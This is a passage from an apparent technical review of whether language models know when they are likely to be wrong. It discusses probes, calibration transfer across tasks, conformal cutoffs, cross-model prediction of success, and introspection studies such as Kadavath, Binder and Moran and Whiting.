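After training on trivia alone, P(IK) still ranked questions better than chance on every new task. It even ranked arithmetic problems more accurately than it ranked trivia questions. But its probabilities were often far off. On LAMBADA its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 scores on any task.

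The model did badly on LAMBADA because it gave nearly every passage a low P(IK). This failure is visible, like that of the earlier indicator that gave every answer a confidence of 0.05. Across the new tasks, P(IK) was more often too low than too high, which is evidence against assuming that unfamiliar tasks always lead to overconfidence. Hein and colleagues' theorem predicts the opposite pattern for image classifiers far from their training data.

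Broader training helped on every task. The gains in the first four rows are unsurprising because those tasks were now familiar, but AUROC also rose from 0.624 to 0.752 on GSM8K, which was still new. Calibration on GSM8K improved too, but the model went from mostly underconfident after training on trivia to overconfident after broader training. This counts as progress on an average measure, although overconfidence is the kind of error that produces silent failures. Kadavath and colleagues also warn that the Brier scores for GSM8K are somewhat misleading, because the model fails most of the problems and gives them a low P(IK), so easy predictions dominate the average.

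Two other results suggest that models trained to predict P(IK) had learned more than a list of trivia topics. P(IK) increased when a question came with a relevant document or a mathematics problem came with a helpful hint, although the training questions had neither. Larger models also ranked questions on new tasks better than smaller ones did. Kadavath and colleagues describe the overall result as partial generalization.

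The same study tested the probabilities that the model assigns to lettered options in multiple-choice questions. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on a very diverse collection of these questions, without any fitting to improve calibration. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, because the model was biased against that option even when given five examples of the new format. The questions covered the same subjects, so a change of format alone can make a confidence signal unreliable even if it works across many subjects.

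### A probe and a predictor that uses only the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, repeated the trivia experiment on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and used a very simple probe. It takes the activations $h$ at the last token of the question, before the model has generated anything. Let $\mu_{\text{true}}$ be the average of these activations over the questions the model goes on to answer correctly, $\mu_{\text{false}}$ the average over those it gets wrong, and $\mu$ the midpoint between the two. Then

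$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The score measures how far a question lies in the direction of questions the model gets right. It is not a probability, so the main results measure only discrimination.

For comparison, the researchers trained classifiers that have no access to the model's activations. A separate system from OpenAI turns the text of each question into 3,072 numbers, and the classifier learns from these to predict which questions the model answers correctly. The researchers tried both logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which are more flexible. They also asked each model to state its confidence, which needs no training. Every other method learned from TriviaQA alone. The table gives AUROC, averaged here over the six models.

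| Test questions | Question text, boosted trees | Question text, logistic regression | Internal probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
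| GSM8K | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

On familiar trivia questions, the boosted trees ranked first and the internal probe third. On questions about birth years, cities and medals, the order of the three methods was reversed. A developer who chose a method by its trivia results would have picked the worst of the three for all of these other questions. This illustrates the underdetermination argument from the previous section with real predictors instead of the invented indicators A and B.

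This reversal may occur because the text classifier learns which topics the model knows well. Suppose a model knows more about films than about geology. In a mixed set of trivia, a question's topic then predicts quite well whether the model will answer correctly, and a classifier that uses only the text can learn this. But the city questions all ask which country a place is in, so their topic is always the same. The model's activations may still differ between place names that appeared often in its training data and those that did not. Classifiers using either kind of information score similarly on trivia, and the difference shows only on a new set of questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues similarly conclude that the text predictors probably rely on accidental features of the questions.

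However, the probe differs from the text predictors both in the information it uses and in being far more rigid, since it only compares two averages. Rigidity alone may help on new data. The two text predictors had identical information, and the more flexible one did better on trivia but worse on the new factual questions. Applying the same difference of averages to the question text would show how much of the probe's advantage comes from the model's activations.

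Some individual models are also exceptions to this pattern. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, the probe outperformed logistic regression even on trivia, by 0.826 to 0.759. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe did worse than logistic regression on Olympic medals. The stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B ranked arithmetic problems better than its probe did, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.835.

Three of the new sets are similar to trivia because they also ask for single facts. Simple arithmetic, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", is less similar, but the probe still worked on it. None of the methods worked on GSM8K. The probe needed only 2,560 trivia questions to match the results of training on the full set of 48,540, but its AUROC on GSM8K stayed near chance however many it was trained on. The activations did contain some relevant information, since a probe trained on GSM8K itself classified about two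 thirds of the problems correctly.

The six models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, while models of similar size in a 2026 study described below solved over 93%. A probe trained on trivia might do better with models that are good at such problems, so this failure may be due as much to how the models were working as to mathematics in general.

### Thresholds from one task on another

AUROC also doesn't show whether a fixed cutoff will still work on new questions. For Ministral 8B, the probe trained on trivia ranked city questions with an AUROC of 0.84. But when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the cutoff that suited the training data, the probe sorted only 50% of the city questions correctly, compared with 77% for a probe trained on city questions. For Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, the corresponding figures were 52% and 94%, despite the AUROC of 0.835. The scores kept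 much of their order on the new questions but shifted as a whole, so the old cutoff was in the wrong place.

A user could move the cutoff using a few dozen marked answers from the new task, but would have no reason to do so without knowing that the task had changed.

A 2026 study gives a clearer picture of such shifts because it measures probabilities as well as rankings. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. They define capability calibration as agreement between the confidence $s_i$ for a question and $\mu_i$, the share of the model's attempts at that question that are right. Their measure is

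$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - \mu_i)^2.$$

If a model answers a question correctly in 70 of 100 attempts, a confidence of 0.7 gets a capability score of 0. The ordinary Brier score for a single attempt would average 0.21, because the outcome of that attempt is partly chance. In general, the capability score equals the expected ordinary score minus the average variance of the outcomes. The target is close to that of P(IK), but uses 100 sampled answers per question instead of 30.

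Linear probes were trained on one set of questions at a time and tested on the others. The table shows the capability scores for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. SimpleQA contains hard factual questions, and MATH contains math problems harder than those in GSM8K. The last row shows how often the model is right.

| Probe trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
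| TriviaQA | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| SimpleQA | 0.569 | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.783 |
| GSM8K | 0.257 | 0.863 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| *Model's accuracy* | 65% | 4% | 96% | 96% |

The two worst scores in the table, 0.863 and 0.853, are nearly equal but would have opposite effects on a user. The model gets only 4% of SimpleQA right, so the probe trained on GSM8K can score 0.863 there only if it fails silently, reporting high confidence on most of the questions the model gets wrong. The probe trained on SimpleQA must be reporting low confidence on GSM8K problems, which the model almost always solves. Like P(IK) on LAMBADA, it is generally underconfident.

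A probe that had learned only the base rate of its training questions would get about the same two scores. A constant confidence of 0.958, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, would score at least (0.958 − 0.039)², or 0.84, on SimpleQA, where its accuracy is 0.039. A constant 0.039 would do equally badly on GSM8K. The probes probably learned more than the base rate, but carrying it over to the new questions is enough to explain most of their error. Confidence failed in the same way in the earlier screening example.

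Yang and colleagues conclude that probes generalize reasonably well within a domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently from one domain to another. The table supports the within-domain claim for transfer from GSM8K to MATH, but for factual questions the result depends on the direction of transfer. The probe trained on TriviaQA did fairly well on the harder SimpleQA, while the probe trained on SimpleQA did worse on TriviaQA than random numbers would have (0.569 against 0.264). Similar subject matter therefore doesn't ensure that a probe generalizes if the questions differ greatly in difficulty.

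How well the probe transferred also depended on the model. The probe trained on trivia scored 0.027 on GSM8K for gpt-oss-20b, slightly better than the probe trained on GSM8K, but 0.138 for Olmo-3-7B and 0.241 for Qwen3-8B.

For Olmo-3-7B, a probe trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K did nearly as well on each task as a probe trained on that task alone (0.115 compared with 0.110 on TriviaQA, and 0.037 compared with 0.036 on GSM8K). On SimpleQA, it did as well as the TriviaQA probe. It did worse than both single-task probes on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, but better than both on GPQA, a harder set of exam questions. Training on varied data therefore helped most when the test questions resembled some of that data.

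### Separate directions for separate tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) see the limits of transfer as more fundamental. Their probes use the activations at the end of the model's answer, where more information is available than at the end of the question. The Apple study covers three small open models and seven question sets on general knowledge, biology and mathematics.

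Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on the others, but there was little transfer to or from biology and mathematics. A linear probe is a direction in the space of activations, so the researchers compared probes by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For most pairs of tasks the cosine was below 0.5, and probes that pointed in similar directions transferred better. When the researchers restricted each probe to as few activation values as possible, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones.

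"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for this. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space used here would almost always have a cosine within about 0.05 of zero. Cosines well above that suggest that the tasks share something. The similarity of two probes also explains only about 35% of the variation in how well they transfer.

A probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task, and no weighted sum of probes trained separately on the six tasks closed the gap. A design that could send each input to a suitable network among 16 small ones did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

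These results fit the trivia experiments better than the title suggests. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that probes trained on their small datasets pointed in mostly unrelated directions, except for the pair trained on cities and birth years. In both studies, signals carried over among factual questions but failed on math word problems. The studies disagree most clearly on simple arithmetic. The trivia probe handled it well in one study, while in the other, signals did not carry over between arithmetic and factual questions. The studies used different arithmetic questions and took activations from different points, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

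Azizian and colleagues also measured how the failure would affect a cautious user. They wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of a model's wrong answers on a task the probe had not been trained on. In the clinic example, this would limit the share of errors that the indicator misses. They compared the ordinary cutoff with conformal prediction, which uses marked examples to choose a cutoff that guarantees an error rate, and with a version of conformal prediction designed for several tasks.

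| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cutoff | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Version for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

With the ordinary cutoff, the average share of wrong answers the probe accepted was only slightly above the limit, but in a fifth of the tests it accepted 69% or more. Standard conformal prediction met the limit on average but exceeded it by a wide margin on some tasks. With the version of conformal prediction for several tasks, the probe accepted less than 30% of the wrong answers in at least four fifths of the tests, but the user then had to check three quarters of the right answers as well. A careful cutoff can make silent failures visible on a new task, but it cannot restore the probe's ability to rank right answers above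 wrong ones.

### Differences between subjects within one test

Probes need access to a model's activations, which users of commercial systems rarely have. Without it, they can only ask the model to state its confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, collected stated confidence from 33 recent models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4. Cacioli asked each model to answer 1,500 MMLU questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 100, then sorted the questions into six groups and computed AUROC for each group.

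| Group of subjects | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

This result shows that a single figure for a model can hide large differences between subjects. It is not strictly an out-of-distribution test, because nobody fitted the stated confidence on one group and tested it on another. Applied subjects such as law and medicine ranked first in all 500 resamplings of the questions, and formal reasoning and science nearly always ranked in the last two places. The differences among the other groups were too small to establish. Difficulty doesn't explain the order in any simple way, since the models' accuracy was lowest on the applied questions.

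The evidence is much weaker for a single model. The most striking case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485, or chance level, on natural science. That gap is larger than the margins of error, but a search through 33 models for the widest gap will turn up an extreme one. When Cacioli split the questions at random into two halves and compared each model's profile across the six groups, the typical correlation between halves was only 0.16. A user therefore can't use the atlas to learn in which subjects to trust her model.

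The likely reason is that good models make few errors. Half of the model-and-subject combinations had 20 errors or fewer, and an AUROC based on so few errors is unstable. Measurement faults can distort AUROC even more. The first version of the atlas reported an AUROC of 0.530 for GPT-oss-120B and presented this result as a distinct type of failure. Cacioli later discovered that the software had recorded a confidence of 50 for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers because it found no number in the response. On the 518 usable answers, AUROC was 0.800.

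Changing how the models were asked mattered at least as much as changing the subject. Twenty of the models had also taken a separate test in which they could keep or withdraw each answer. A model's performance on that test did not correlate with how well its stated confidence worked on MMLU.

The atlas also shows that a model can score better without getting better at recognizing its limits. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, two open models from Google, AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions on which the older one had been confidently wrong, so most of those silent failures disappeared because the model no longer made the errors. But on the 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was 91. Claude Opus 4.5 did become less confident in its errors. On the questions that both it and Opus 4.1 got wrong, and on which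 Opus 4.1 had been confident, confidence fell from 89 to 81. An improvement like Gemma's helps users on questions the model has learned to answer, but gives little reason to expect lower confidence when the model gets questions on another subject wrong.

### Training a model to be less certain

If a correction fitted on one task does not suit another, one could instead change the model so that its probabilities need less correction. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* because a temperature chosen on one dataset often fails on another. The evidence is mixed, since Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected a model's overconfidence on three evaluations, after training on human preferences had distorted its probabilities.

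The method of Jin and colleagues, called CALM, gives each possible output $y$ its own temperature $\tau_y$ and its own shift $l_y$, so that the probability is proportional to

$$e^{\,z_y/\tau_y + l_y}.$$

Ordinary temperature scaling is the special case in which all temperatures are equal and all shifts are zero. CALM chooses these values during training, in two linked steps. One step trains the model to give the right answers under the current temperatures and shifts. The other adjusts the temperatures and shifts to raise the entropy of the predictions on held-out questions, which spreads probability more evenly over the possible answers. Raising entropy alone would push the predictions towards a uniform guess, but fitting the training answers counteracts this.

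Jin and colleagues report good calibration on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with a particular advantage outside the training domain. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, chosen because training on human preferences had left them badly calibrated. That choice suits the method, because the step that raises entropy uses no correct answers and so pushes confidence in the same direction whether it is too high or too low on the held-out questions.

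This is a sensible direction for models that are overconfident everywhere, and it may carry over well because it does not depend on the answers to one set of questions. But confidence on a new task can also be too low, as it was for P(IK) on LAMBADA and for the probe trained on SimpleQA. Those were separate signals with their own training, so they don't show that CALM would fail. Still, a test limited to overconfident models can't establish whether CALM would work on a task where the model is already underconfident.

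## Whether a model knows itself or only judges how hard a question is

A confidence signal could work on every subject and still contain no information about the particular model that uses it. Some questions are harder than others for all language models, and a signal that measured only this difficulty could carry over from trivia to law to arithmetic. Model-specific knowledge is information about what a particular model can do, beyond how hard a question is for models in general.

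Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. A judge who estimates difficulty perfectly, but knows nothing about either model, assigns a confidence to each question.

| Questions | Number | Model A | Model B | Judge's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | right | right | 1 |
| Contested | 10 | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| Contested | 10 | wrong | right | 0.5 |
| Hard | 20 | wrong | wrong | 0 |

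Models A and B each get half of the contested questions right, so the judge's confidence is perfectly calibrated for each, with an AUROC of 0.98. If questions on other subjects have the same mix, the judge does equally well there and passes every out-of-distribution test. But on the 20 contested questions, the judge can't predict which model will be right.

A user who asks only A, or only B, gets 70 right answers. If the indicators contained model-specific knowledge, she could send each contested question to the model that answers it correctly and get 80. If she relies on A and accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.5, she gets ten silent failures, all on questions that B answers correctly.

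The overall AUROC barely reflects the problem, since even a perfect indicator for A would raise it only from 0.98 to 1. Researchers therefore have to examine the contested questions separately, or check whether an outsider can predict a model's success as well as the model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) propose comparing the model with an outsider. They also count transfer to very different questions as evidence that a model draws on knowledge of itself, because they think links between a question's features and the chance of a right answer rarely hold across such different sets. Difficulty could be an exception if a model can recognize it in any subject.

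### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues recognized that P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is, and tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture. Model A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web pages. The researchers then trained each model to predict whether it would answer trivia questions correctly. The test set had 650 questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B did.

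| Questions | Mean P(IK), model A | Mean P(IK), model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's average score was higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other model got right. If both models had judged only difficulty, and judged it alike, their averages would have risen or fallen together between the two groups. But the differences are only 0.055 and 0.068, and the scores for the two groups overlapped heavily.

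Even this small effect might not come from anything inside the models. A's training labels recorded A's own successes, so its P(IK) could have learned from them that A is weak on sports, for example. Anyone with the same records could learn that too. Kadavath and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they trained each model on both its own records and the other model's. The table shows the AUROC on test questions.

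| Model making the prediction | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B predicted itself better than A predicted B, but A had no advantage over B in predicting A. Kadavath and colleagues call this result mixed but encouraging. B may have been the better predictor overall, which would have hidden A's advantage and exaggerated B's. Averaging the two comparisons removes any such overall difference and leaves a self-prediction advantage of about 0.013.

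Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the exchange with much larger models. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would correctly answer exam questions from the MMLU collection. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama 78.2%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU correctly, so always predicting a right answer would do about as well.

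Xiao and colleagues also trained one small model on the graded answers of eight models, and compared it with eight separate copies, each trained on the answers of one model. The shared predictor had a higher AUROC for all eight models, by 0.041 on average. It had seen eight times as many graded answers as each copy, and training on the other seven models' answers evidently helped it predict the eighth's, as one would expect if success depends mostly on features that models have in common.

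### What 20 models say they can answer

These experiments trained models to make predictions, but most users just ask a model whether it can answer. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) put that question to 20 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2. The six sets of questions covered general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics (two sets) and scientific programming. Each model had to say yes or no before attempting an answer, and the researchers later compared this with its result.

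They first used factor analysis to measure how much the models' confidence had in common. The method assumes that each model has a hidden score for each question and says yes if the score is above that model's threshold. Suppose one model says yes to 80 of 100 questions, and another says yes to 40 of those 80 and to none of the other 20. The ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41. But the second model never says yes when the first says no, as would happen if both ranked the questions identically and the first had a lower threshold. The tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely the hidden scores agree, is therefore 1.

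Moran and Whiting calculated this correlation for every pair of models and found that a single common scale could account for about 55% of the variation on the general-knowledge questions. One scale was also dominant for academic subjects and law, though less so. On these questions the models differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The results for mathematics and programming did not fit a single scale, and some of them violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

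The models agreed about which questions looked hard, but their common scale was only a rough guide to real difficulty. For general knowledge, it correlated at 0.59 with a similar scale based on the models' actual results. The correlation fell to 0.23 when the researchers kept only questions on which both the share of models answering correctly and the share saying yes were between 10% and 90%. Some of that drop is automatic, since removing the easiest and hardest questions lowers almost any correlation. Still, the correlation on such questions was below 0.2 in nine of the eleven comparisons across the six sets, so the models' shared judgment of difficulty was often wrong there.

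### Whether the more confident model does better

Even if a shared scale accounts for most of the variation in confidence, some of the rest may reflect model-specific knowledge. To test for this, Moran and Whiting compared every pair of models question by question. The difference in confidence is 1 if model A's answer is yes and model B's is no, and the difference in performance is 1 if A is right and B is wrong. Each difference is 0 when the two models have the same result and −1 when their results are reversed. Kendall's $\tau$, used earlier for the rankings of satellite-image encoders, measures how well the two differences match across all the questions. Moran and Whiting call this pairwise calibration, although it measures discrimination.

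Anything that makes a question equally hard for both models cancels out in the subtraction. The average $\tau$ was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Statistical tests showed an effect beyond chance, but it was tiny.

Most of the signal also had a trivial source. A model that refuses every question and always rates itself unable to answer can produce a high $\tau$ when paired with a competent model, because the competent model is more confident and more successful on many questions. The score then depends only on how well the competent model picks out the questions it gets right, which a model that only judges difficulty could also do. The same effect occurs in milder form whenever one model is generally weaker. When Moran and Whiting restricted the comparison to pairs with similar accuracy, the signal disappeared on every set but one.

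The exception was the easier set of mathematics problems, where the average $\tau$ was 0.072 and did not shrink when the two models were equally accurate. But the signal came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had special training in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and reported the result. Moran and Whiting discount this because they define metacognition as assessing an ability without using it.

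That exclusion matters for a theory of self-knowledge but much less to a user, because trying a problem is a good way to find out whether one can solve it, and the result is information about this particular model. The drawback is that the model has to attempt the problem before the user can decide whether to ask for an attempt. It is also unclear why the signal should disappear when two reasoning models are compared. If each model's attempt shows whether it can solve a problem, differences in their confidence should still match differences in their results. Perhaps two such models differ too rarely in which of these problems they solve for the test to detect the match.

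A user might predict a model's success better by asking other models too. Moran and Whiting asked one or two models per set the yes/no question 20 times and took the share of yeses as the model's confidence. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, this confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.62, while the share of all the tested models that said yes about themselves predicted Haiku's success with an AUROC of 0.75. For GPT-4o on mathematics, the values were 0.63 and 0.74. An average over many models is less noisy than one model's answers, so the comparison doesn't prove that Haiku had no knowledge of its own.

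### Information in the activations

Moran and Whiting tested yes/no statements, not internal activations. A yes/no statement omits how likely the model is to be right, since it may say yes both to a question it would almost certainly get right and to one it would get right six times in ten. They found signs of this loss. On academic subjects, a simple classifier predicted GPT-4o's success with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o's own repeated answers. The classifier used features of the question and counts of words like "maybe" and "wait" in GPT-4o's reasoning about whether it could answer.

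Information in a model's activations doesn't necessarily help predict its errors. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic. A probe detected these errors from the activations with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model configurations tested, but it was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

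Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared probes on a model's activations with predictors that had only the question's text. A better test of model-specific knowledge is to compare those probes with ones that predict the same model's success from a second model's activations on the question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues ran this test in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), using models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and one of 32 billion as a check. On the complete question sets, a model's own activations usually predicted its success no better than another model's did.

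Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the models were too similar for this test to work. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so signs that one would succeed also predicted the other's success. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that just one of the two models got right. The table shows the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best probe fitted to another model.

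| Model | Trivia, all questions | Trivia, contested questions | Mathematics, contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

All four models had a small, statistically significant advantage on contested trivia and none on mathematics. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the first layers, appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects the retrieval of facts from memory, which differs from model to model, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure.

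However, the contested questions favor the model's own probe. Exactly one of the two models is right on each question, so any signs in the other model's activations that it will succeed are misleading here. The advantage is good evidence that activations contain some model-specific information, but it overstates how much a user would gain from that information on ordinary questions.

So the negative result for yes/no statements does not extend to activations on factual questions. But the model-specific part is small on those questions, and researchers have not yet found it on mathematics without letting the model attempt the problem.

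### Predicting one's own behavior

The strongest evidence that language models have some access to themselves comes from a different task, in which the right answer depends entirely on the model. Binder and colleagues asked models about their own behavior in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might see the start of a sentence and have to give the second character of the continuation it would write, or say whether its next number in a sequence would be even.

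Without special training, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer. After training on examples of its own behavior, it reached 49.4% on new kinds of prompts. Llama 70B, trained on the same examples, predicted GPT-4o's behavior with only 36.6% accuracy. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. A general difference in ability cannot explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

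In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on answers from a different model, without giving it any new questions about itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%. They suggest that the model simulates its own answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about.

This advantage did not appear when Llama had to predict whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. The models also failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write, and most other tests of self-knowledge showed no consistent improvement.

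A model can predict its own answer without being able to judge whether that answer is right. For example, a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia could predict that answer perfectly and still have full confidence in it. Self-prediction alone does not prevent silent failures, because whether an answer is correct also depends on the world.

### Acting on confidence

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on animals, which cannot describe what they know but can decline a difficult test. In his Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate has done on earlier questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of getting the team as many right answers as possible. A model with knowledge of its own abilities would keep the questions it can answer and delegate the rest.

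Many of the models, especially newer ones, did this to some extent. Ackerman measured the correlation between a model's decisions and its earlier results on the same questions, after removing the effect of topic, question length and similar clues. The highest correlation across all models and four question sets was 0.3. Clues to difficulty often influenced the decisions at least as much as the model's own uncertainty, and they could mislead. For example, several models passed on questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the teammate well enough for the team to beat both of its members, on two sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

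Ackerman interprets the remaining correlation as limited introspection. But he controls only for a question's visible features and its difficulty for people, including estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer, and not for how often other language models get it right. A question about an obscure researcher's birthplace may look no harder than one about a famous researcher's, yet be much harder for every model. Part of the correlation could therefore come from the shared difficulty that Moran and Whiting found, and the two studies may not conflict.

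In a second game, Ackerman told models that an earlier answer had been wrong, without showing it to them, and asked for a different one. A model can do this reliably only if it can tell what it would have said. Three OpenAI models changed their answers more often than they did after a neutral request to choose again, and none of the simpler strategies he considered could explain the pattern. Even the best models made only about half the change that perfect self-prediction would produce. Like the experiments by Binder and colleagues, this game tests whether a model can predict its own answer, not whether it can tell if that answer is right.

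### People also rely on cues

If judging difficulty from cues does not count as self-knowledge, people may have less of it than they think. The psychologist Asher Koriat, whose 1997 paper Moran and Whiting cite as foundational, argued that people use cues to infer how well they have learned something and cannot inspect it directly. Some cues belong to the material, such as how closely related two words in a list are, and others come from the person's own processing, such as how easily an answer comes to mind.

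How easily an answer comes to mind is only a cue, but it depends on the person's own memory, and an observer who sees only the question doesn't have it. Someone who relies on cues can therefore still have self-knowledge, as long as the cues vary from person to person.

For a language model, familiarity could be a cue of this kind. Ashuach and colleagues stripped questions down to their names and nouns and found that these alone accounted for much of the success in predicting whether a model would answer factual questions correctly. A model is likely to have learned something about a name that appeared often in its training data. But most large models are trained on much the same public text, so names familiar to one are usually familiar to the others. That may be why familiarity behaves so much like general difficulty, even though it could in principle be specific to one model.

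Familiarity with a subject also fails predictably as a sign of knowing the answer. Someone may know a singer very well without knowing where her grandmother was born. If people or models base their confidence on how familiar the name is, they will fail silently on obscure questions about famous people.

### Privileged access or reliability

Philosophers traditionally describe introspection as privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mind that nobody else has. Comşa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition requires less of a language model, only that it correctly describe an internal state and that the state help cause the description.

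Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition of introspection would include a person who learns that he has a fever by reading a thermometer. In their view, a model introspects only if its process is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less, since otherwise one could just as well ask the third party.

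They tested the difference with sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. It contrasts the results of Binder and colleagues with a study in which models' judgments about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than those of other models.

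Under the condition about computation, a reasoning model that solves a problem before stating its confidence has no privileged access, because anyone can have a model attempt the problem. Predicting the second character of one's own output is a doubtful case for the same reason, and Binder and colleagues concede that one could simply run the model and look. P(IK) could in principle qualify, because it estimates in one step what an outsider would learn from sampling and grading 30 answers. But in one of the two comparisons by Kadavath and colleagues, another model trained on the same records made these estimates equally well.

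The physician with her scans needs a confidence signal that is low where the classifier makes errors. A separate program that judged difficulty well would serve her as well as the classifier's own signal, so she doesn't need the classifier to have privileged access to itself. If the shared predictor of Xiao and colleagues is more accurate than a model's predictions about itself, she should use the shared predictor. On this view, whether a model "really" knows itself has no practical importance as long as the signal is reliable.

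Reliability alone is not enough to show *self*-knowledge, because the perfect judge of difficulty was reliable and knew nothing about either model. Self-knowledge also requires information specific to the model, though others could have that information too. For example, a student who has kept all her exam marks knows that she is weak in geometry, and so does her teacher.

A language model can use a record of its own accuracy if it has one. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 18 models statistics on its accuracy in 20 subjects, and all of them reported the figures correctly. Without the statistics, four of the 18 estimated their accuracy worse than if they had guessed 50% for every subject. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which answered 93% of the questions correctly, underestimated its accuracy by an average of 68 percentage points.

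But the student can't learn much from her geometry marks about whether she can read a contract. The shared predictor has a similar weakness. Xiao and colleagues found that it worked well on models it was not trained on, but less well on new sets of questions. Noticing whether an answer comes to mind could work even in a subject with no record of past results. This is the best practical reason to care about privileged access, since records are scarcest for unfamiliar questions. So far, the only evidence for such a signal about correctness is a small advantage on factual questions.

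## Whether a forecaster can detect its own miscalibration

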